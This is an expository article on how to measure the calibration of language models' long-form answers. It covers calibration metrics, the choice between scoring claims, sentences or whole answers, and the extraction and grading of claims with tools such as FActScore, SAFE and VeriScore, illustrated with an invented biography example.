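# Calibration of long-form and open-ended generated answers

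## What calibration is, and why a paragraph complicates it

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a forecaster is and how often the forecaster is right. The idea comes from weather forecasting. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) calls a forecaster well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30 percent of the days for which the forecast was 30 percent. Researchers now apply the same test to large language models. A model's confidence is a number from 0 to 1, given as the probability that what it wrote is correct. Users can rely on that probability only if the model is calibrated.

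With one-word answers the check is simple. A model works through a long quiz and gives a confidence with each answer. Someone then collects the 100 answers that came with a confidence of 0.8 and counts the right ones. If there are 80, the model is calibrated at that level. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use much the same example and write the general condition as

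$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1].$$

Calibration is measured over groups of answers, so a single wrong answer given at 0.8 confidence is not a fault. One in five such answers should be wrong. A model can also be calibrated without being very accurate. If it gets 3 questions in 10 right and gives every answer a confidence of 0.3, it is perfectly calibrated.

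### Measures for short answers

A small invented example illustrates the usual measures of calibration. A model answers 200 quiz questions. It gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.8, and 80 of those are right. It gives the other 100 a confidence of 0.6, and only 50 of those are right.

A reliability diagram plots these results. The answers are grouped into bins by confidence, and each point shows a bin's average confidence against its share of right answers. With perfect calibration, every point is on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Here the first group is on the diagonal at (0.8, 0.8), and the second is below it at (0.6, 0.5). As Guo and colleagues point out, the diagram does not show how many answers are in each bin, so a point far from the diagonal may be based on only a few answers.

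Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin $B_m$ weighted by its share of the $n$ answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration. In the quiz, half the answers have a gap of 0 and half have a gap of 0.1, so the ECE is 0.05.

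The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better, and the score for the quiz is 0.21. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He worried that forecasters were "playing the system" by issuing whatever forecast the scoring rule favored. Squared error removes that temptation because forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probability they actually believe. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

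A Brier score of 0.21 is hard to judge alone, because easy quizzes produce lower scores than middling ones. The natural comparison is a guesser who knows only the overall accuracy $p$ and gives it as the confidence every time. That guesser scores $p(1-p)$. The Brier skill score is the improvement over this reference:

$$\text{Skill} = \frac{p(1-p) - \text{Brier}}{p(1-p)}.$$

The model got 130 of 200 questions right, so $p = 0.65$, the reference is 0.2275 and the skill score is about 0.08. A perfect score is 1, and a negative score means the confidences did worse than the guesser. Brier made the same comparison with ten real rain forecasts. On his scale, which runs twice as high as today's, they scored 0.19 and a forecast of 0.3 every day scored 0.42, so their skill score was about 0.55. Small positive values can still be respectable. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*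 (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) reports that the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast.

How good a published score looks depends on the reference it is compared with. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and reported Brier scores from 0.103 to 0.367. Its reference was a random guesser among four options, who gives a confidence of 0.25 and scores 0.1875. Five of the models did worse. The base-rate reference is stricter for a strong model. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, so a constant confidence of 0.827 would have scored about 0.143. Its actual score of 0.103 is a skill of roughly 0.28 relative to that reference.

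The last common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), concerns only the order of the confidences. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with half credit for ties, as in the formula in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026):

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-}),$$

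where $c^{+}$ belongs to the right answer and $c^{-}$ to the wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The quiz gives 0.66. This ability to separate right from wrong goes by the name of discrimination, and a model can have it with wildly wrong numbers. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) notes that AUROC can be 1 even when the highest confidence among 10,000 answers is 0.001.

### The constant-confidence problem

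The opposite failure is a bigger problem for anyone who reports ECE alone. Suppose the same model had given each of the same 200 answers a confidence of 0.65, its average accuracy.

| Measure | Confidences of 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.65 for every answer |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.2275 |
| Brier skill score (higher is better) | 0.08 | 0 |
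| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.66 | 0.5 |

The ECE is now perfect, but the user has lost the only information the confidences carried, namely which answers to check first. Dawid had already noted that a forecaster who always quotes the long-run frequency of rain is well calibrated but not necessarily good. Other calibration measures have the same problem. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, proved that replacing every prediction with the average prediction never raises the error on any calibration measure known before theirs, whatever the outcomes.

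Real confidence signals can also differ in ways that ECE doesn't measure. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three signals and found ECEs of 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, too close to rank. But the signal drawn from the model's behavior had more than twice the resolution of the confidence the model put into words. Resolution is the part of the Brier score that reflects how much accuracy differs between high-confidence and low-confidence answers. The ECE comparison is loose because the three values came from partly different sets of questions.

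A usable report therefore measures both calibration and discrimination, for instance with ECE and AUROC. The Brier score combines the two, so it is a good single summary but doesn't show which one is causing a poor score. Even good results on both measures don't show that a confidence depends on the answer it is attached to. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a confidence that depended only on how hard each question was and ignored the answer. It reached an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Similarly, a confidence that tracked only how famous a person is might score well across many long biographies but be useless for finding the false sentence in any one of them.

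### Six claims in one paragraph

Every measure above takes two inputs for each item, a confidence and a verdict of right or wrong. Most benchmarks with short answers supply both, although developers seldom use them to measure calibration. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration results in the technical reports of nine recent models. They argue that the formulas still work for open-ended writing, but that neither input has a settled definition there.

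An invented example makes the difficulty concrete. A user asks a model about Elin Marsh, a fictional hydrologist, and gets this paragraph:

> Elin Marsh was born in Dundee in 1931. She studied at the University of Glasgow. Her first book, *Rivers Under Ice*, came out in 1964. Her work was highly influential. She probably advised the Norwegian government on dam safety, and I believe she died in 1998.

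The paragraph contains six claims, where a claim is a single statement that someone can check independently of the rest. Both the paragraph and the facts of Marsh's life are invented.

| | Claim | Wording | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She was born in Dundee in 1931 | Plain | True |
| 2 | She studied at the University of Glasgow | Plain | False: she studied at Edinburgh |
| 3 | Her first book, *Rivers Under Ice*, came out in 1964 | Plain | True |
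| 4 | Her work was highly influential | Plain but vague | No agreed test |
| 5 | She advised the Norwegian government on dam safety | Hedged with "probably" | True |
| 6 | She died in 1998 | Hedged with "I believe" | False: she died in 2001 |

If the model attaches a single 0.8 to this answer, the number could mean either the probability that the whole paragraph is free of error or the share of its claims that are true. If each of six claims had a 0.9 chance of being true, independently of the others, the expected share of true claims would be 0.9, but the chance that all six were true would be about 0.53. Under either reading, a single number also doesn't show the user that the birthplace is right and the university is wrong. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) separates response-level calibration, with one confidence for the whole answer, from claim-level calibration,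 with one for each claim.

Measuring calibration also requires deciding which answers are correct, and grading can go wrong even when a quiz has an answer key. If a right answer is marked wrong, a model that gave it high confidence will look overconfident. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested two models on 100 trivia questions and used software to match each answer against the key. The software marked "Hazell" wrong because it didn't match "James Hazell". After the researchers checked the apparent errors by hand and dropped one disputed question, accuracy rose from 0.86 to 0.909 for one model and from 0.88 to 0.919 for the other.

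Paragraphs are harder to grade. Meyer and colleagues also had one model write 100 biographical claims and a second model grade them against Wikipedia. The grading model marked 20 claims as contradicted, but the researchers overturned 15 of those verdicts. In the final count, 83 claims were supported, 5 were false, and 12 could not be settled using Wikipedia. The sentence about Marsh's influence is also of this last kind. If an analyst counts it as true, 4 of the 6 claims are right; if false, 3 of 6; and if it is dropped, 3 of 5. The measured accuracy of the same text therefore ranges from 0.50 to 0.67.

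Measuring calibration also requires a way to get a confidence from the model. A language model assigns a probability to each token, meaning each word or piece of a word, and for a one-word answer that probability is a reasonable confidence. For a paragraph, the product of the token probabilities is the probability of that exact wording. "She was born in Dundee" and "Dundee was her birthplace" make the same claim but split the probability between them. Analysts therefore use substitutes, such as asking the model for a number or counting how often other sampled answers agree. The calibration result depends on the method used to get the confidence as well as on the model. For one of the two models in the trivia test, ECE was 0.029 when the model gave its confidence along with the answer, 0.064 when the confidence came from agreement with three further samples, and 0.133 when a second prompt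 asked how likely the finished answer was to be true. These figures are rough, since there were only nine errors among 99 answers, but all three are for the same set of answers.

Finally, the paragraph gives its readers no numerical probabilities. It states the wrong university as plain fact but attaches "probably" to the correct claim about Norway. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that people tend to act on wrong answers that sound confident and double-check right ones that sound hesitant. Readers may also interpret "probably" differently, with one taking it to mean 0.6 and another 0.85, so a model could assign an accurate probability to claim 5 and still leave most of its readers with a different one.

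To measure calibration on such text, an analyst must first decide what counts as a claim, then split the answer into claims and grade them. The analyst must set the rule for grading vague and half-true claims before seeing any confidences, because otherwise it is too easy to pick the rule that makes the model look well calibrated. Each claim then needs a confidence from a source that has no access to the grades. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a working system with a similar sequence, in which one model extracts claims of at most 15 words, a verifier scores each claim, and the system converts those scores into confidences. Because the confidences come from the verifier, a test of that system needs a separate grader, or it would be comparing the verifier with itself.

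The analyst can compute a score only after this, and must still apply the formulas above with care. If the model has mixed up Marsh with another hydrologist, most of the six claims will fail together, so the analyst should not count them as six independent trials. The wording needs a different test, one that measures what a reader comes to believe. The analyst can translate each hedge into a probability, or can give the paragraph to readers, ask them to forecast the answers to related questions, and check whether those forecasts are calibrated. If they are, researchers call the text linguistically calibrated.

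## Choosing the unit: a claim, a sentence or the whole answer

Before scoring a long answer, an analyst has to choose whether to score each claim, each sentence or the whole answer. The choice determines which of these a confidence of 0.7 applies to. It also affects the result, because a model can be perfectly calibrated at one level and poorly calibrated at another.

### Two meanings of 70 percent

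A single confidence of 70% in a long answer can mean a 70% chance that the whole answer is correct, or an estimate that 70% of it is correct. In *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) find both readings inadequate. The first does not account for partly correct answers, and the second is only the model's grade for its own answer, which does not show how sure the model is of that grade.

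Their solution is to replace the single number with a probability for every possible grade. Suppose a grader marks answers from 0 to 5, and the analyst rescales the marks to run from 0 to 1. The model then spreads its confidence over six levels, as in these two invented answers:

| | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | Expected grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
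| Answer B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 |

A single confidence of 0.7 would make answers A and B look the same, even though they differ in how they could be wrong. Answer A is probably flawless but may be worthless, while answer B is mostly right but almost certainly contains errors.

To score such distributions, Huang and colleagues extend ECE to several grades and call the result ECE-M. Let $h(A,s)$ be the model's confidence that answer $A$ deserves grade $s$, and let $Y$ be the grade it receives. The error for one grade is

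$$\text{ECE}(s) = \mathbb{E}_A\,\bigl|\Pr(Y=s \mid h(A,s)) - h(A,s)\bigr|.$$

If the model gave a hundred answers a 0.5 chance of scoring 0.8, about fifty of them should score 0.8. ECE-M averages these errors, weighting each grade by how often it occurs:

$$\text{ECE-M} = \sum_{s} \Pr(Y=s)\,\text{ECE}(s).$$

ECE-M ignores the distance between grades, so predicting 0.8 for a perfect answer is no better than predicting 0. It can also be low when the confidences are useless. Suppose all six grades are equally common and the model always puts all its confidence on grade 0. The gap is 5/6 for grade 0 and 1/6 for each of the others, so ECE-M is only about 0.28. In one of the paper's tests, a baseline that behaved much like this scored 0.282, the second-best result of six methods.

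Huang and colleagues therefore report two further measures. One is the correlation between the expected grade according to the model and the expected grade according to the grader. The other, selective F1, tests whether the confidences help pick out good answers. The analyst sets a quality bar $\tau_s$ and a confidence bar $\tau_c$, and the model gives an answer only if

$$\sum_{s \ge \tau_s} h(A,s) \ge \tau_c.$$

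Precision $P$ is the share of the selected answers that meet the quality bar. Recall $R$ is the share of all the answers meeting that bar that the model selected. The score combines them:

$$F1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

With a quality bar of 0.8 and a confidence bar of 0.6, the model would give answer A, which has a 0.7 chance of meeting the quality bar, and withhold answer B, which has a 0.5 chance. But a model can also get a high selective F1 just by writing good answers. If 80% of its answers meet the quality bar and it gives every answer, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.89, even if its confidences carry no information.

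### Definitions for claims and for answers

An alternative is to keep simple right-or-wrong verdicts and apply them to claims. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* supplies the definitions. Suppose an answer contains $N$ claims, and claim $i$ has confidence $c_i$ and a 0-or-1 verdict $y_i$. Claim-level calibration is the quiz condition applied to claims:

$$\Pr(y_i = 1 \mid c_i = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

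For the answer as a whole, the paper averages the verdicts, so an answer with seven true claims out of ten has a grade of 0.7. It averages the claim confidences in the same way:

$$\bar{y} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i, \qquad \bar{c} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i.$$

Response-level calibration requires that answers with an average confidence of $p$ have an average grade of $p$, or $\mathbb{E}[\bar{y} \mid \bar{c} = p] = p$. This version of response-level confidence estimates the share of claims that are true, not the chance that the whole answer is free of error.

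The formulas for ECE and the Brier score still work when the grade is a fraction, and the paper treats this as allowing a direct comparison between the two levels. For the Brier score, that comparison is misleading. If each answer has 25 independent claims, each given a confidence of 0.7 and each true 70% of the time, the Brier score is 0.21 for claims. For whole answers it is 0.21/25, or about 0.008, because the share of true claims in an answer is usually close to 0.7. The model is perfectly calibrated at both levels, and the score is lower for whole answers only because of averaging.

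A true claim can also be beside the point. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Level Confidence Calibration and Self-Correction*, give each claim a relevance score $r_i$ and multiply its correctness by that score before averaging:

$$\text{grade} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i r_i, \qquad \text{confidence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i.$$

They then compute ECE from these two values and call the result fact-level ECE (F-ECE). Despite the name, F-ECE compares averages for whole answers, so errors on different claims in one answer can cancel out.

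The weighting also requires confidence to reflect a claim's relevance as well as its truth. Suppose a user asks where Elin Marsh, the fictional hydrologist, studied, and the model correctly says that she studied in Edinburgh and was born in Dundee. If it is certain of both claims, and their relevance scores are 1 and 0.2, its confidence is 1 but its grade is 0.6. F-ECE would treat the model as overconfident although both claims are true. To give relevant claims more weight while still measuring confidence in their truth, an analyst can weight both correctness and confidence by relevance and compare $\sum r_i y_i / \sum r_i$ with $\sum r_i c_i / \sum r_i$.

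### Why neither level implies the other

Yuan and colleagues describe fact-level calibration as a stricter standard than response-level calibration. *Atomic Calibration* reports larger calibration errors for claims than for whole answers. These findings come from particular models and methods, however. Two small examples show that good calibration at one level does not guarantee good calibration at the other.

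In the first example, every answer has ten claims with this pattern:

| Claims in each answer | Confidence | Number true | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| All 10 | 0.7 on average | 7 | 0.7 | 0 |

The response-level error is 0 because the average confidence and the share of true claims are both 0.7, but the claim-level ECE is 0.3. The confidences are worse than uninformative, since claims given a confidence of 0.5 are true more often than claims given 0.9. A user who checked only the low-confidence claims would find one error in each answer and miss two.

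The second example reverses the problem. A model produces equal numbers of two types of answer, X and Y, each with two claims.

| Answer type | First claim | Second claim | Average confidence | Expected share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Confidence 0.5, true 40% of the time | Confidence 0.5, true 40% of the time | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Y | Confidence 0.5, true 70% of the time | Confidence 0.9, true 90% of the time | 0.7 | 0.8 |

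Type X supplies two of every three claims at 0.5, so the overall accuracy of claims at 0.5 is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.7)/3 = 0.5. The claims at 0.9 are true 90% of the time, so the claim-level error is 0. But the model is overconfident by 0.1 on type X and underconfident by 0.1 on type Y, so the response-level error is 0.1. If a single wide bin contained both types, the measured response-level error would also be 0, because their combined confidence and accuracy are both 0.6.

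Claim-level calibration doesn't carry over to the whole answer here because the accuracy of a claim at 0.5 depends on its neighbor. Such a claim is true 40% of the time beside another claim at 0.5, and 70% of the time beside a claim at 0.9. If each confidence stayed accurate whatever the other confidences in the answer were, average confidence would have to match average accuracy too. An analyst can look for this problem by measuring claim-level calibration separately for different kinds of answer, such as biographies of famous and obscure people.

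### From claim confidences to one number

The mean, minimum and product of the claim confidences are three common ways to compute a confidence for the whole answer, but they estimate different quantities.

The mean of the claim confidences estimates the share of claims that are true. If the confidences are accurate, the mean is right on average, whether or not the claims are independent. The product estimates the chance that every claim is true, but it is exact only if errors occur independently. The minimum is an upper bound on that chance, because an answer can't be more likely to be entirely true than its least likely claim. It is a good estimate only when the other claims are almost sure to be true whenever the least likely one is.

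With ten claims at 0.95, the mean is 0.95 in every case, but the chance that all ten are true varies widely:

| How errors occur | Chance that all ten claims are true |
|---|---|
| Never more than one in an answer | 0.50 |
| Independently | 0.60 |
| All ten claims stand or fall together | 0.95 |

The lowest and highest values are the limits when the analyst knows the ten confidences and nothing about dependence. King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, give the general bounds for a method that breaks "the agent completed its task" into smaller claims:

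$$\max\Bigl(0,\; 1 - \sum_i (1-c_i)\Bigr) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{all true}) \;\le\; \min_i c_i.$$

Their method itself uses the product, on the assumption that the smaller claims are independent given the record of what the agent did.

Claims in a biography are often far from independent. Suppose there is a 0.9 chance that the model is describing the right Elin Marsh. If it is, each of six claims is independently true with probability 0.95. If it is describing someone else, all six are false. The calibrated confidence for each claim is therefore 0.855. The product of the six confidences is 0.39 and the minimum is 0.855, but the chance that all six claims are true is 0.66.

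*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives an exact formula for the error in the product. For two claims it reduces to

$$\Pr(\text{both true}) = c_1 c_2 + \text{Cov}(y_1, y_2).$$

When the two claims tend to be true together, the covariance is positive and the product is too low. With more claims, the correction is a sum of similar terms, one for each claim except the last. Each term measures how that claim's truth varies with whether all the later claims are true.

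Published accuracy figures suggest that errors cluster strongly within sentences. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) graded biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash and found that 72% of claims and 46% of sentences were correct. The sentences contained about five claims on average, so if errors were independent, only about 20% of sentences would have been correct. The comparison is rough, because sentences vary in length and the researchers dropped subjective claims from the claim-level figures but not from the sentences. Still, the gap is wide enough to make independence a poor default assumption for biographies.

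Conditional probabilities avoid the assumption that claims are independent. The chance that claims A and B are both true is the chance of A times the chance of B given A. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this rule to test whether a model's confidences are consistent. If a model is 0.9 confident that *Rivers Under Ice* was Marsh's first book, and 0.8 confident that it was published in 1964 given that it was her first, its confidence in both claims together should be 0.72. The test needs no answer key, but passing it doesn't establish calibration, since consistent confidences can still be too high or too low.

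The steps in a mathematical solution build on earlier ones. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) has a language model draw a graph of the claims, with an arrow from one claim to another if the second relies on the first. A step may follow correctly from a false premise, so judging it alone is of little use. The sensible unit is the step together with everything it relies on.

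Mathematics also shows the limits of learning claim confidences from final results. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to give a confidence for each step of a solution, although they had correctness labels only for the final answers. They therefore needed a rule for combining the step confidences into a confidence for the answer, and considered the product and the minimum. For ten steps at 0.8, the product is 0.11 and the minimum is 0.8. Neither rule can guarantee that the individual steps are calibrated, even if the answer's confidence is, because different sets of step confidences can give the same result. Under the product rule, ten steps at 0.95 give about 0.6, and so do nine certain steps and one at 0.6.

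### Matching the unit to the decision

Someone who must accept or reject a whole document, such as a leaflet on drug doses, needs to know the probability that it contains no false claims. If a few small errors are tolerable, the probability that the grade is above a threshold is more useful, and Huang and colleagues' distributions provide it. The mean is unsuitable for either purpose. A long enough document with a mean confidence of 0.95 may be almost certain to contain an error.

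*AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on financial requests, sorts answers from the Kimi K3 model into four groups by number of claims. The share of answers with at least one unconfirmed claim rose from 43% in the group with the fewest claims to 81% in the group with the most. The share of claims that were unconfirmed stayed between 3.6% and 4.6% in all four groups. The developers caution that length may not be the cause of the increase. They also found that the two measures can rank systems differently, and they recommend reporting both.

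To decide which claims to check, a user needs a confidence for each one. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* connects these confidences to actions, such as searching for evidence on a doubtful claim or sending it to a person. If the confidences are calibrated, a user who accepts claims with a confidence of 0.85 can expect about 15% of them to be false. The user can't infer this error rate from a response-level confidence of 0.85, as the example with ten claims per answer showed.

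Scoring sentences takes less computation than scoring claims. Ordinary software can split text into sentences, whereas extracting claims normally takes a language model, and Bouchard and colleagues had about five times as many claims as sentences to score. Sentences are also easy to highlight for a reader. But one wrong date can make a sentence false even when everything else in it is true. Bouchard and colleagues also found that confidence scores separated right from wrong less well for sentences (best AUROC 0.72) than for claims (0.80).

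*AGSC* (2026) splits only some sentences into claims. It compares each sentence with other answers sampled from the same model and keeps the sentence whole if those answers mostly support or mostly contradict it. If they mostly do neither, it splits the sentence when support and contradiction differ by more than a set amount, and otherwise skips it as irrelevant. This saves work, but the scores mix sentences with claims and leave out the skipped text. An analyst measuring calibration should report results for sentences and claims separately and state how much text the method skipped.

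The mean claim confidence is a reasonable starting point for ranking several answers to the same question. Bouchard and colleagues tested how well different summaries of the claim confidences tracked the share of an answer's claims that were correct. The mean did best overall, and switching to the minimum lowered the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. The test favored the mean because the target was also an average. The researchers note that the minimum may be better in high-risk uses, where the aim is to flag any answer with a doubtful claim. Another problem with the mean is that it ranks an answer with one safe claim above a detailed answer with twenty claims and one mistake. Relevance weights don't fix this if the safe claim is relevant, so a fair ranking also needs some measure of what each answer leaves out.

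## Splitting an answer into claims and grading them

Most published systems use five steps to turn a long answer into a list of graded claims. The grader is either a person or a language model. The examples below come from the paragraph about Elin Marsh, the fictional hydrologist.

1. **Extract the claims.** "Her first book, *Rivers Under Ice*, came out in 1964" becomes one claim or several.
2. **Make each claim self-contained.** "She studied at the University of Glasgow" becomes "The hydrologist Elin Marsh studied at the University of Glasgow".
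3. **Drop what nobody can check.** "Her work was highly influential" goes, unless the analyst has set a rule for vague claims.
4. **Retrieve evidence.** The system searches Wikipedia or the web for each remaining claim.
5. **Assign a label.** The grader compares the claim with the evidence and marks it supported or not.

The extraction step should separate hedges from claims. The grader should see "Marsh advised the Norwegian government on dam safety" without the "probably", because it judges only whether the claim is true. The analyst keeps the hedge to test the wording separately. An extractor that discarded hedged sentences as opinions would remove the claims the model had marked as uncertain.

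*A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) lists four properties of a good claim: it states one indivisible fact, keeps the original meaning, is verifiable, and makes sense without the surrounding text. These properties can conflict, since some statements lose their meaning when split.

### The main graders

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) established the usual method in *FActScore*. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. A language model split each sentence into short statements, annotators revised the splits, and other annotators checked each statement against Wikipedia. The score is the share of statements that Wikipedia supports. It was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for the search-based PerplexityAI. Two annotators labeling the same biography agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending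 on the system.

Human grading cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built automatic graders. These retrieve passages from the person's Wikipedia page and prompt a language model to judge whether each statement is true or false. The best version for each system came within 2 percentage points of the human score, but it was less reliable on single statements. On ChatGPT's biographies, the version that missed the overall score by 0.4 points had an F1 of 0.71 at finding unsupported statements. Another version had a higher F1 of 0.80 but overestimated the overall score by 6.8 points, because it mostly erred by accepting unsupported statements. Calibration is measured from the individual verdicts, so a grader's accuracy on the overall score is a poor guide to whether it is suitable for measuring calibration.

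Wei and colleagues (2024) went beyond biographies with LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics, and a grader, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). After extracting claims, SAFE rewrites vague references and removes claims it judges irrelevant to the question. It then checks the rest with a search engine, which *HalluLens* (2025) describes as a way to keep the evidence current. SAFE's summary score, F1@K, combines the share of claims that have support with a recall term that reaches its maximum at K supported claims. The recall term stops a model from scoring well by writing very little.

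Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VeriScore*, objected that both systems try to check everything, including opinions and anecdotes. They also found that SAFE's relevance check removed 11% of 211 claims, and that 58% of the removed claims were relevant. Their extractor reads each sentence with its neighbors and takes only claims about an event or state that outside sources could confirm. Annotators preferred its lists to those from SAFE's extraction and rewriting steps in 334 of 360 judgments. VeriScore then has a model grade each claim using up to ten search results. GPT-4o, the grader the researchers chose, had an F1 of 0.84 on supported claims and 0.73 on unsupported ones, measured against human labels for 320 claims.

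*LITCAB* (Liu, Khalifa and Wang, 2023) was an early use of this procedure for calibration. GPT-3.5 extracted the claims and matched each one to a passage in the answer. The confidence in each claim came from the tested model's token probabilities for that passage, and GPT-4 checked the claim against Wikipedia. Liu et al. used these confidences and grades to compute ECE and the Brier score over claims.

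Later systems mostly change how the grader searches. *VeriFastScore* (2025) builds on VeriScore and aims to be faster. *EAVer* (2026) groups related claims, reuses evidence and searches only when the grader is not confident enough to decide without it. That saves money, but if the grader and the tested model have learned the same mistake, skipping the search would hide it. VeriScore is still used with newer models. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs it on GPT-5, for which the 2024 agreement figures are no guide.

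Newer benchmarks test the graders. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), FastFact-Bench has 400 long answers from five sources, with human annotations for both the extraction and the verdicts. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from long research reports written by AI agents. Their grader reads the whole report for context and queries the retrieved documents in detail. It was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE, so agreement measured on biographies may be a poor guide to agreement on harder material.

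### How splitting changes the score

Without the vague claim about influence, the Marsh paragraph has five claims, and three are true. An extractor that splits text more finely would divide the birth claim into a place and a year, and the sentence about the book into four claims: Marsh wrote *Rivers Under Ice*, it is a book, it was her first, and it came out in 1964. That makes nine claims, of which seven are true.

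Suppose the model gives each of the original five claims a confidence of 0.8 and each of the four extra claims a confidence of 1.

| | Five claims | Nine claims |
|---|---|---|
| Share true | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| ECE | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.79 |

Every measure improves although the text is the same, because the extra claims are easy and the model assigns them high confidence. In a real case from Song and colleagues, SAFE split one statement about a museum into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place."

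*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) confirmed that a text's FActScore depends on how the text is split into claims. Two models' scores are therefore comparable only if the same extractor split both models' answers. Even then, a model that writes dense sentences may yield more easy claims than one that writes plainly. Extracting fewer, larger claims does not fully solve this, because a claim with several parts fails if any part is wrong.

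Extractors also miss claims. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark built from peer reviews, compared several extractors and chose a small model with an F1 of 0.707 over larger ones that reached 0.895 and 0.915, partly to save money. The small model's precision was 0.889, which implies that it found only about 59% of the claims it should have. If the missing claims are harder than the rest, the calibration result describes only the easier part of the text.

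Lost context can make a true claim look false. Suppose there is also a novelist called Elin Marsh, born in Leeds. Without the word "hydrologist", a search for "Elin Marsh was born in Dundee" may return the novelist's page, and the grader will reject a true claim. Song and colleagues' annotators could not agree on whether "Jessica Barboza was born in São Paulo" was supported, probably because several people have that name. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) tests how much the omitted context changes the verdict. Its extractor, Claimify, does not choose an interpretation when a sentence has several plausible readings. The original text supported 99% of Claimify's claims, so invented claims need not be a large problem.

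Graders differ in how they treat irrelevant claims. In FActScore's human evaluation, annotators could label a statement irrelevant, and the published figures imply that such statements counted against the score. Leaving them out would raise PerplexityAI's score from 71.5% to about 85%. Automatic graders often give credit for any supported claim, even an irrelevant one. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods of training models to be more factual. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that produced long answers. In a calibration test, the analyst should report irrelevant claims separately so that padding doesn't improve the result.

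### "Not supported" is not "false"

A grader can only compare a claim with the evidence it has. If no web page mentions Marsh's work for Norway, a two-label grader will mark that true claim "not supported", the same label it gives the claim that names the wrong university.

Song and colleagues' annotators labeled 320 claims using search results and found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. Accuracy is 0.55 if the inconclusive claims count as false and 0.95 if they are dropped. The researchers looked further into 15 of the inconclusive claims. Two were too vague to check, and one had support on the full web page. For the other twelve, more searching turned up only one weak contradiction.

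When Wikipedia is the source, true claims are most likely to be graded as unsupported if the subject is obscure. Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 statements about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support, and found support for three. The sample is small, but it points to a bias that makes a model look overconfident when it is correctly confident about a poorly documented person.

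The choice of source can also affect comparisons between models. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the evidence source or the grading model moved scores more than any of the training methods did. *FactAlign* (2024), however, reported very little effect from replacing SAFE's Google searches with Wikipedia. Its counts of supported claims correlated at 0.93 with SAFE's, and its counts of unsupported claims at 0.82, but counts can correlate even when the graders disagree about individual claims.

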